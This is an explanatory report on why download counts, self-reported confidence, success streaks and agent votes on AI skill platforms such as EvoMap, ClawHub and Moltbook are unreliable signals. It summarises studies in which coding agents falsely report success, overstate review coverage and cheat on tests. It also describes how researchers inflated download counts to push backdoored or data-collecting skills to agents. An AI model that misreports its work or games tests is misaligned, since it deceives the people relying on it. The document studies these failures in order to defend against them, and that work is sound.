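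They then ran the remaining Genes' commands in an isolated container that had the necessary language runtime but no Capsule. A real test of a solution should fail when the solution is missing, so if a Gene's commands still passed, they also counted that Gene as trivial.

| Validation commands | Share of Genes |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Trivial, found by text patterns | 16.0% |
| Trivial, found by running them without the solution | 2.2% |
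| Possibly real | 15.8% |

The last figure is a maximum, because a command that fails in an empty container due to a missing file may still check nothing important once the file is there. More than half of the Genes that had any commands had only trivial ones.

The first three rows add up to the 84 per cent figure that Ye and colleagues emphasise but describe inconsistently. Their abstract applies it to "approved assets", their results to Genes, and their conclusion to agents. Only the version about Genes matches what they measured. The abstract also overstates the finding by saying that all of these used vacuous tests, when most had no test. A copy of EvoMap's *AI Agent Integration Guide* that a user uploaded to ClawHub in February 2026 lists validation commands as an optional field, so the rules allow an author to leave it blank.

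Empty tests also undermine the success streak, which counts how many times in a row the Capsule has passed validation. If the test only prints a word, the streak goes up with every run. An agent could honestly report a streak of 300 for a fix that nobody has ever checked.

### Reports of success on failed work

Agents also wrongly report success when there is no ranking to climb. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of the reports, and three or more in 13 per cent.

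To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, they also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often made real progress. In one case, an agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the requested change never arrived. In another, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a simple stand-in for the main program and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung the next time the user tried it. An EvoMap author could publish work like this with a high confidence and a passing test.

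These claims came from errors that users noticed, so they show the types of error better than their frequency. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to state how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window, and the instructions did not pressure the agents to lie. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

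Even by this lenient standard, the agents failed to cover every file in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 53 per cent of those incomplete runs they claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 28 per cent they didn't mention the gap. Agents that made this false claim missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

Training is one probable cause. Yang and colleagues point out that the rewards used to train models may favour correct code and signs of completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure. A model trained this way could learn to describe its work as complete without any plan to deceive a platform.

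How often agents report false success depends on the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had done what the customer asked. Agents claimed success in 45 per cent of their failures on airline tasks and 48 per cent on retail tasks, but in only 3 per cent on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may have made fewer false claims on telecom tasks because the customer could check, but telecom was the only domain with such a check, and it may have differed in other ways.

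Advani also studied older models that recorded "success" or "fail" in a status field after using personal apps. Of the failed runs with a recorded status, 76 per cent were marked "success". This figure excludes two of the four agent designs, which recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. Under EvoMap's guide, every Capsule must include a similar field and is eligible for distribution only if its self-reported outcome score is at least 0.7.

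Newer agents have the same problem on tasks designed to be difficult. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered the conditions under which agents used websites. Four of six text-based agents reported finishing at least 99 per cent of the altered runs, but 54 to 85 per cent of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported finishing only about 65 per cent of runs, but more than half of those had also failed. In one run, an agent returned an item to a shop, received a forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status.

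Feedback on individual steps doesn't necessarily stop agents from reporting failed tasks as complete. In *RUIBench* (2026), where agents controlled robots, 82 per cent of Claude Code's failed attempts and 71 per cent of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. In a further comparison, telling the agent which of its actions had failed reduced the share only from 88 to 81 per cent. The tests were deliberately hard, so these rates are not an estimate of the error rate of ordinary bug fixes.

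### Confidence that does not separate good work from bad

A confidence score that was too high would still be useful if the error were predictable. If fixes with a stated confidence of 0.9 worked half the time and those with 0.8 worked a third of the time, a platform could convert the scores to those success rates. Ranking depends mainly on discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to work that succeeds than to work that fails. It depends less on calibration, which means getting the average level of confidence right.

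*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both. One agent attempted 100 programming tasks, and a second agent built on the same model read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could inspect the code but not run the tests. In the last column, 0.50 is no better than chance and 1.00 is perfect.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance that a success gets a higher estimate than a failure |
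|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three were far too confident, but the last column is the bigger problem for a ranking. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost eliminated their calibration error but made them no better at separating patches that worked from those that failed. Seeing the finished patch didn't seem to help either. The models' earlier estimates, made from the task description and the existing code, separated successes from failures slightly better, although the sample was too small to be sure. The researchers suspect that a plausible-looking patch raises the reviewer's confidence.

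*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence across a wider range of tasks. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks. Newer models may well do better, but their stated confidence would be useful for ranking only if they improved at discrimination as well as calibration.

The confidence field on EvoMap hardly varies. In the data that Ye and colleagues collected, the middle half of values lay between 0.89 and 0.97. Raising a Capsule's confidence from 0.89 to 0.97 changed its intrinsic score by less than 0.01. Promotion requires a confidence of at least 0.5, which is far below what authors normally enter, so the requirement excludes few Capsules.

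EvoMap's instructions may contribute to this. The *AI Agent Integration Guide* advises agents that want higher scores to "Maintain high `confidence` and `success_streak`" and to keep their changes small. It also tells new agents to study three to five promoted Capsules before publishing, and to note their confidence range, size of change and summary length. A human developer would probably take this as advice to work carefully, but a language model filling in a required field may enter a number like the ones it has just seen. Nobody has measured how much the guide affects what agents enter, but an agent can inflate its reports just by following it.

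### When agents test their own work

Tests that agents write for themselves can reveal little even when they are much better than EvoMap's empty ones. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. The agent's own tests were passing at the end of 73.8 per cent of stages. Of those stages, 52.7 per cent also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4 per cent of all stages. These figures imply a pass rate of about 44 per cent for the other stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests was only weak evidence of better work.

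Agents also failed to notice the earlier error in 95 per cent of the stages that followed a failed one. The errors carried forward, and the agents passed 63 per cent of first stages but completed only 29 per cent of whole features. A Capsule that builds on an earlier one could inherit a fault in the same way.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) shows that a thorough-looking test can pass on broken code. The benchmark replaces working code with a deliberately broken version and checks whether an agent's tests fail. In one task, it replaced a whole function for processing emails with a line that always returned zero. GPT-5.4 had written a test for emails that the program had already seen, where the correct result happened to be zero, and all three of the test's checks passed on the broken version. The paper reports that agents repeatedly wrote comprehensive tests that checked the expected case but not what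 should stay unchanged or should never happen.

Mocks, which are simple stand-ins for parts of a system that are slow or awkward to test, can also weaken self-written tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to add mocks than non-agent contributors, and warned that tests with mocks may be less effective at checking real interactions. For instance, the shop agent might test its timeout fix against a mock payment service that always answers immediately, so the test would pass without producing the delay that crashed the shop.

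Human developers write weak tests too. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests by agents and people in open-source projects and did not find the clear gap in quality it expected. Weak checks made up about 15 per cent of the agents' checks, a somewhat higher share than in people's tests, but the study concluded that the agents' tests weren't dramatically worse. On EvoMap, however, the author's test may be the only evidence that a fix works, with no colleague reviewing it.

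Agents can also tamper with tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating, and frontier models frequently did. Stronger models generally cheated more. But these results are a poor guide to ordinary work, where an honest solution exists. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps by four coding agents and found no case in which an agent had marked a test to be skipped, or in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the project's original tests failed. It confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had done. In one, the agent reported that its single test had passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests. On this evidence, EvoMap should expect agents to overstate their work more often than they tamper with tests.

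### Helping honest agents report better

If much of the error is honest, better questions might reduce it. Kaddour and colleagues asked the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, and the share of failed patches given at least 70 per cent confidence fell from 72 to 45 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. For the other two models, confidence fell more on the failed patches than on the successful ones, which would help a ranking, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

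A separate judge may also do better than the agent itself if it can see the right evidence. In a small experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a separate judge wrongly accepted progress at a rate of 0.44 when the measure of success was hidden and zero when the specification was visible. Agents judging their own work had a rate of 0.50 even when the specification was visible.

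Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, tested a more concrete remedy. They recorded the tests that repair agents ran and repeated each one on the original, buggy code. A test that also passes there cannot show that the agent fixed the bug, by the same logic as running EvoMap's commands without the Capsule. Compared with a simple reminder, telling agents the result of this check reduced the share of tasks they closed without adequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points. It also raised the share of evidence that could detect the bug by 7.4 points, with no measurable loss in successful repairs.

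The improvement is modest, but an EvoMap author could make the comparison before publishing, since it needs only the old code and one extra run. If the payment service had recovered by itself, the test would have passed on the unpatched shop too, which would have shown that the timeout fix wasn't needed to pass it. Catching an author who enters a streak of 10 without running anything still requires someone else to run the fix.

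## Download and usage counts

A usage count records only that a request reached the platform's server. The platform usually doesn't know why somebody sent the request or what happened afterwards. Downloads are supposed to come from other people, though, unlike a self-reported streak of successes, which an author can invent.

Suppose the page for the web shop's timeout fix shows 400 downloads after a week. One company's agent starts from scratch every hour and downloads the fix each time, for a total of 168 downloads. Another 142 come from security scanners and mirror sites, which automatically copy whatever a registry publishes. The last 90 come from 60 other operators, of whom 35 run the fix and 20 solve their problem with it. These numbers are invented, but real download counts can exceed the number of operators helped for all of the same reasons.

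The platform could report 400 requests, 61 users or about 20 successes. Requests are the easiest to count because the server receives them. To count users, the platform has to work out which requests came from the same party, often using only accounts and network addresses. Successes happen on the users' own machines, so the platform relies on their agents to report them, as EvoMap does for its reuse count. These agents have less reason to lie than the author, unless one operator runs both, but they can still be wrong, as Advani's customer-service agents often were.

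### Downloads without a user

The clearest measurements of automated downloads come from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. For *Download pumping*, researchers at the security company Tenable published test packages and repeatedly uploaded new versions. Each new version drew well over 100 downloads from mirrors, scanners and analysis programs, with no human user involved.

| What changed in each new version | Average downloads per version |
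|---|---|
| Only the version number | 136 |
| Only the version number, in a package with an installation script | 142 |
| The version number and the installation script | 158 |

Attackers often hide malicious code in installation scripts, so Tenable expected scanners to take more interest in the second and third packages. If scanner interest explains the difference, the package that looked most suspicious got the highest count. There was only one package of each kind, so the differences could be chance, but the basic finding is clear. Tenable also cites npm's description of its download counts as naive by design, with little filtering of bots.

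Attackers have already exploited this. The publishers of a package called ambar-src uploaded 428 harmless versions in two hours. When they added malicious code three days later, the package had more than 30,000 downloads and a long version history that made it look well maintained.

Even deliberate requests can be useless. A researcher at Aikido, another security company, found documentation with instructions to run packages that nobody had ever published. The researcher registered 14 of the package names as placeholders to stop attackers from taking them. Over six months, the placeholders received 121,539 downloads, although they contained nothing those users were looking for.

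### Two demonstrations on ClawHub

In early 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a deliberately harmless backdoor (a hidden way into a user's system), then inflated its download count to more than 4,000. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that the registry didn't limit the rate of requests or check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly. The skill rose to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

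By March the registry had both of these checks, according to Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*. It limited how many requests a user or network address could make, and it ignored repeat downloads of a skill within the same hour. But the checks applied only to the normal download process. The developers had accidentally left open to the public a separate function that raised the counter without any checks, so anyone could add downloads that had never happened.

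Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and inflated its download count by more than 20,000. The skill ranked first in its category within minutes. Over the next six days, users' agents ran it about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies, and Silverfort's own test agent chose it too. Each time, the skill sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain, which a real attacker could also have collected. Silverfort reported the flaw that let it inflate the count on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

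Silverfort sells security products, and its report promotes a plugin that scans skills, so the company has an interest in making the danger sound serious. The developers fixed the flaw, which confirms that it existed. The 3,900 executions are also a usage count, and a single agent running the skill every hour would have added 144 in six days, so the number of people affected may have been much lower. Neither demonstration included a similar skill with an accurate download count for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the users came because of the fake downloads.

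### Faked downloads on npm

People were faking npm downloads long before agent skills existed. In 2021 the developer Andy Richardson generated nearly a million downloads in a week for a package that nobody used. In 2026 Tenable added 17,000 downloads to a test package in about an hour from one office laptop, and found that repeat requests still counted as downloads. *Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages* (McCarty, 2025) describes ten malicious packages whose publishers made them appear to have millions of downloads.

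The largest case came to light in September 2026, after the security company JFrog had spent six months tracking an operation it named Equation of Compromise. *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), a newsletter from the security company Reput.io, summarises the case. Two dozen packages posing as mathematics and finance libraries had more than 370 million downloads between them, an average of about 15 million each. Almost none of these downloads came from real users. The operators had set up throwaway GitHub projects that only installed the packages over and over. They stole about €250,000 in cryptocurrency before the copies on npm were taken down.

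This method is harder to block than Silverfort's. Silverfort raised a counter without downloading anything, which a platform can prevent by counting only completed downloads. The npm operators' machines installed the packages, so every one of their downloads would still have counted.

### Fake stars on GitHub

A GitHub star is partly a bookmark and partly a vote, but developers use a project's star count as a measure of popularity when choosing software, and some investors look at it too. Each account can star a project only once, so nobody can raise the count by clicking repeatedly. People who sell stars get around this limit by using many accounts, and usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100.

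*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred the same projects at around the same time, with at least ten projects each receiving 25 or more stars from the group within 30 days. Sellers of fake stars find the second pattern hard to avoid because they have to deliver the stars on time and want to reuse their accounts.

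The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 projects. A project with fake stars hasn't necessarily bought them, since sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore counted a project as part of a fake-star campaign only if it had a month with more than 50 suspected fakes that made up over half of that month's stars, and if fakes made up over a tenth of all its stars. This left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The problem grew sharply in 2024, and in July of that year about one in six of the projects that received at least 50 stars had been part of such a campaign.

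Nobody can confirm from public data that a particular star is fake, so the researchers tested their method indirectly. It found 81 per cent of the projects and 76 per cent of the accounts in a malware campaign that others had already exposed. By January 2025, 90 per cent of the 18,617 projects it flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that the method finds suspicious projects, but weaker evidence that their stars were fake, because GitHub may have removed many of them for spreading malware or pirated software. The researchers also chose the threshold of 50 by judgement, based on the batches that sellers offer.

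Fake stars didn't help honest projects much, because they attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects appeared in the available records of GitHub's Trending page. This suggests that the page's ranking filtered out most of them, although the records covered only five programming languages. Brief attention is enough for malware, however, and most of the projects seem to have been malware posing as game cheats, pirated software or cryptocurrency tools.

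### Whether honest counts track quality or safety

A count might be useful if nobody faked it, and two studies of skills partly test this. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, had AI agents audit the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub for malicious code, for code that did more than the documentation declared, and for dangerous combinations with other skills. The audit found nothing wrong with 9.9 per cent. It approved another 59.8 per cent with minor findings and marked 30.4 per cent "conditional", meaning they had potential risks and needed a closer look. The paper's headline claim that over 90 per cent failed is misleading, because that figure includes the 59.8 per cent that the audit approved.

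Guo and colleagues divided the skills into 25 groups by number of downloads. The conditional share stayed between about 20 and 35 per cent in every group, with no clear trend, so a skill among the most downloaded was about as likely to have problems as one among the least downloaded.

A single model, Nex-N1, carried out the whole audit, and the share of skills marked conditional depends heavily on the auditor. When eight models audited the top 20 skills, that share ranged from 5 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex to 45 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Random mistakes by the auditor would also make any real link between popularity and risk look weaker. The sample covered only the top 7 or 8 per cent of the skills then on ClawHub, so it can't support the paper's claim that popular skills are as risky as little-used ones. The researchers took their download ranking on 16 March, the day Silverfort reported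 that anybody could change the counts.

*Beyond Maliciousness* also covers less popular skills, but it excludes the most popular ones and those that nobody used. It distinguishes signs of malicious intent from risk, which is the damage a skill could do with the access it uses, whatever its author intended.

| Share of skills | Least popular group | Middle group | Most popular group |
|---|---|---|---|
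| Signs of malice, ClawHub (by downloads) | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Signs of malice, SkillsMP (by stars) | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Risk, ClawHub (by downloads) | 62.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| Risk, SkillsMP (by stars) | 35.5% | 38.0% | 42.6% |

On ClawHub, the most-downloaded group of skills had fewer signs of malice than the least-downloaded group, but groups with adjacent download counts did not clearly differ. On SkillsMP, signs of malice showed no trend with popularity. Risk rose with popularity on both sites, probably because widely used skills do more. For example, a skill that manages a user's email needs access to that email, while a style guide needs no access. On this evidence, a high download count is at best a weak sign that a skill's author is honest, and no sign that the skill would be harmless if something went wrong.

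A package can also become malicious after it has become popular. *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026) describes three npm packages, with more than 500 million weekly downloads between them, that began stealing login details on 4 August 2026. Their popularity came from earlier versions. Databricks, a data and AI company, examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 to October 2026. Hijacked legitimate packages made up 7 per cent of them but more than 99 per cent of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. This is largely because a few very popular packages will dominate any total of downloads. It doesn't mean that popular packages are more likely to be hijacked, but far more users are exposed when one is.

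Agent skills can also spread malware on a large scale. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a malicious campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026 before anyone disrupted it.

None of these studies tested whether popular skills work better than unpopular ones. They might, because users notice when a skill fails and stop recommending it, whereas they can use an insecure skill for months without noticing anything. The lack of a clear link between popularity and security therefore doesn't rule out a link between downloads and usefulness. He and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a project's stars, another popularity signal, did not correlate highly with its downloads or installations.

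### Repairs and what they leave open

Rate limits and rules against repeats are the simplest repair. ClawHub's hourly rule would have stopped O'Reilly's method, but it lets one network address add 24 downloads a day to the same skill, so 24 addresses could add 4,032 in a week. It would also count all 168 downloads by the agent in the opening example that downloads the timeout fix once an hour.

Counting each account only once would reduce those 168 downloads to one. If scanners don't log in, their downloads would also be excluded, and the count would fall from 400 to about 61. But one party can run many accounts, as the fake stars show. Counting network addresses instead can undercount users, because a company's 500 machines may share a single address.

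Another repair is diminishing returns, as in the capped logarithmic bonus that ClawHub uses in its search ranking. Suppose a registry gives each skill up to 100 points for how well it matches a search and then adds a popularity bonus:

bonus = 5 × log₁₀(1 + downloads), up to a maximum of 20

Each tenfold increase in downloads adds about 5 points. The table compares this with a linear bonus of one point per 500 downloads, which has the same maximum.

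| Downloads | Linear bonus | Logarithmic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| 4,000 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 20,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Compared with a linear scale, a logarithmic scale reduces the reward for large-scale faking but increases it for small-scale faking. Going from 1,000 downloads to 10,000 adds 5 points instead of 18, while O'Reilly's 4,000 downloads would earn 18 of the 20 points instead of 8. If a list ranks skills by downloads alone, taking logarithms doesn't change the order.

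Three competing skills show who gains from the rule. The fake one has 10,000 invented downloads.

| Skill | Match | Downloads | Total, linear | Total, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 70 | 5,000 | 80.0 | 88.5 |
| New | 80 | 10 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Fake | 66 | 10,000 | 86.0 | 86.0 |

The fake skill ranks first under the linear rule. Under the logarithmic rule, it has already reached the maximum bonus, so more fake downloads can't lift it above the established skill. It still ranks above the new skill, which matches the search much better, and about 7,000 fake downloads would have been enough for that. The logarithmic rule therefore mainly protects skills that already have many downloads.

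Lowering the maximum bonus does more for newcomers. If the registry divided the logarithmic bonus by four, so that it could never exceed 5 points, the new skill would score 81.3, the established one 74.6 and the fake 71.0. But real popularity would also count for very little, which is a loss if downloads reflect usefulness.

A platform could instead count only downloads that lead to a reported success. This would exclude scanners and users who never run what they download. But an operator who can fake a download from an account can usually fake a report of success from it too, so the platform would still have to know who controls the account.

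Comparing a count with something harder to fake can help a platform decide what to inspect. Hao He and colleagues found 738 published software packages that belonged to projects with suspected fake-star campaigns. Each project had at least 54 stars, but 70 per cent of the packages had no other open-source packages depending on them. Such a mismatch is a good reason to inspect a package, but it doesn't prove cheating, because honest packages may have no dependents either.

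## Votes and reviews given by agents

Unlike a download, a vote expresses an opinion, and many opinions combined can be more accurate than any single one. This is the main reason for letting agents vote. But combining votes helps only if the voters make different mistakes, and agents that run on the same few language models often share theirs.

### When a majority is right

The case for pooling goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The version in *Bridging Dependence* (2026) covers an odd number of voters who choose between two options, are equally reliable, and err independently of each other. If each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and it becomes almost infallible as the group grows. For n voters who are each right with probability p,

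P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k above n/2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) counts the ways to pick them.

Suppose three agents independently judge whether the web shop's timeout fix works, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a figure of 93.8 per cent for 14 such voters, with ties broken by a coin toss. By the same theorem, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each agent were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 35 per cent of the time with three voters and about 2 per cent of the time with 101.

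Once the votes are in, the probability that the majority is right depends only on the margin. If the 14 voters split 8 to 6, that probability is 84.5 per cent, the same as for a vote of 2 to 0. A fix with 501 upvotes and 499 downvotes therefore has no better support than one with two upvotes and no downvotes, although it looks far more thoroughly reviewed.

### Why a thousand votes can be worth five

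If two agents run on the same model, the second agent's vote may add little to the first. Statisticians measure this with the effective number of votes. The average of n independent votes, each with variance v, has a variance of v/n. If every pair of votes has a correlation of r, the variance rises to (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Setting this equal to the variance for a smaller number of independent votes gives

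effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If agents' votes are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of r, the average of n votes is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. For 1,000 votes with a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000 / 200.8, or about five. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the number of equivalent independent votes can never exceed 1/r.

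| Votes cast | Effective votes, r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula compares the variances directly only if all the voters' errors are equally variable. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how often a majority is right from the effective number. By that method, 1,000 agents who are each right 70 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, reach the right verdict about 83 per cent of the time, whereas 1,000 equally accurate but independent agents would almost never be wrong.

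The correlations researchers have measured between judges' errors are higher than 0.2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the same 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent, and it was not meaningfully better than the best single model. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, and the study concluded that adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

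Combining votes from agents built on one model can still improve accuracy a little if the agents see different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at city council meetings by running one model three times, with different examples or context each time. The majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best single run. Three independent classifiers with the same accuracies would have reached about 94 per cent.

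Shared errors matter most when they fall on the contributions a platform most needs to catch. Suppose 80 per cent of fixes are ordinary, and each agent judges 85 per cent of those correctly. The other 20 per cent hide the error message without curing the fault, and each agent judges only 20 per cent of those correctly. A single agent is then right 72 per cent of the time. A crowd of thousands gets nearly every ordinary fix right and nearly every disguised one wrong, so adding more agents won't raise its accuracy above 80 per cent. The correlation between the agents' errors in this example is about 0.34, the same as between model families in *SynthAVE*. If half of all fixes were disguised, a single agent would be right 52.5 per cent of the time and the crowd only 50 per cent.

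Nobody has measured how correlated voters' errors are on an agent platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5 per cent of Moltbook agents name a model in their profile, but 89 per cent of those name Claude. If the other agents use similar models, and if their errors are as closely related as those of models from the same family in *SynthAVE*, any number of their votes would be worth no more than two independent votes.

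### What model judges favour

Models also share preferences that have little to do with quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared models' choices between pairs of answers with people's choices. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. They also tested for a preference for length by padding 23 answers with reworded repetition. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 9 per cent of the time. Newer models may therefore resist crude padding.

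A preference for similar models may be harder to remove. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this holds on agent platforms, upvotes will favour fixes written by whichever model most voters use, and more capable models won't necessarily make the voters more independent.

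In *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, tested what attracts Moltbook agents. The researchers saved a copy of the feed of new posts, replaced one post with one they had written, and showed the feed to agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The agents skipped or downvoted posts that pushed for engagement and responded much less to posts in languages other than English. They responded well to first-person narratives, open questions, and posts about agents' own settings and skills. The researchers suspect that posts about settings and skills did well because agents already have those terms in their context. Zenity reported no rates, so the size of these effects is unknown.

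Data from the live site also fit a preference for familiar material. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) found that posts on themes suggested by Moltbook's own instruction file averaged 73 upvotes, compared with 18 for other posts. The posts on suggested themes also scored higher for naturalness, so their quality may explain part of the gap. A few very large vote counts can also distort averages like these.

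Earlier votes can also influence later ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment from 2013 in which a single upvote made people 32 per cent more likely to add another. On Moltbook, the number of comments on a post correlates with its upvotes at 0.32. Agents may be following the crowd, or popular posts may appear in more agents' feeds.

### Votes and karma on Moltbook

Moltbook agents can sort posts by "hot", "new", "top" or "rising". Upvotes and downvotes affect how high a post ranks and raise or lower its author's karma, which determines the author's position on a public leaderboard. Zerhoudi and colleagues have the largest dataset of these votes.

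| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |

The votes that exist are concentrated among a few agents. The top 1 per cent of agents received 43.5 per cent of all upvotes, and the median agent has 1 karma, compared with an average of 29. In a separate dataset of 20,040 posts from Moltbook's first twelve days, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) also found that attention was extremely concentrated.

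There is little sign that the skew in votes reflects differences in the quality of posts. Upvotes have a correlation of only 0.06 with a post's word count and 0.02 with whether it contains a link. These are crude measures of content, and correlations can miss a lot when most posts have no votes and a few have thousands. Karma provides stronger evidence. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had published four posts. No post in the dataset had more than 7,858 upvotes, so votes on four posts could not account for that total. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that something other than participation allocated the karma.

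One reason for the shortage of votes is that Moltbook's instructions originally recommended upvoting but left it out of the checklist that agents follow on each visit. Around 1 March 2026, the platform told agents to upvote everything they "genuinely enjoy". Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the result as a 10.7 per cent rise in the rate of upvoted comments, though the rate only went from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The new instructions may have increased voting, but the evidence is weak because the rise was small, the data cover only four days, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly.

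### Vote counts that don't add up

In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth describe a post that said it would get many upvotes and reach first place in Moltbook's main community. It then reached the top with 26,729 upvotes and 124 downvotes. They suggest that agents respond to confident, direct claims. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with Zenity's finding that agents skipped or downvoted pushy posts.

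The size of the vote is suspicious in itself. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 27,269 agents up to 5 February, with at most 10,037 active on any one day, so nearly every recorded agent would have had to upvote the post. The four highest-scoring posts in that dataset have between 586,000 and 731,000 points each, which ordinary voting by the recorded agents could not have produced. One Moltbook post from the same period described a timing flaw that could let a single agent's vote count many times, but nobody has shown that this flaw produced those scores.

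Vote totals also differ between datasets. The top four posts in Zhang and colleagues' dataset have 2.8 million points between them. Ning Li's averages imply only about 1.8 million upvotes on all 91,792 posts in a dataset from roughly the same days. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who covered a further month, found 3.2 million on 1.3 million posts. The platform may have removed votes, or the researchers may have collected different posts at different times. Either way, Moltbook's early vote totals are a poor record of what agents liked.

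Zenity found posts that had stayed at the top of Moltbook's "hot" list for more than 17 days, although the site's public code includes a formula that should make posts sink as they age. Zenity estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to enter the top ten. Agents kept fetching the same old posts and commenting on them again, which helps explain comment counts of up to 113,000.

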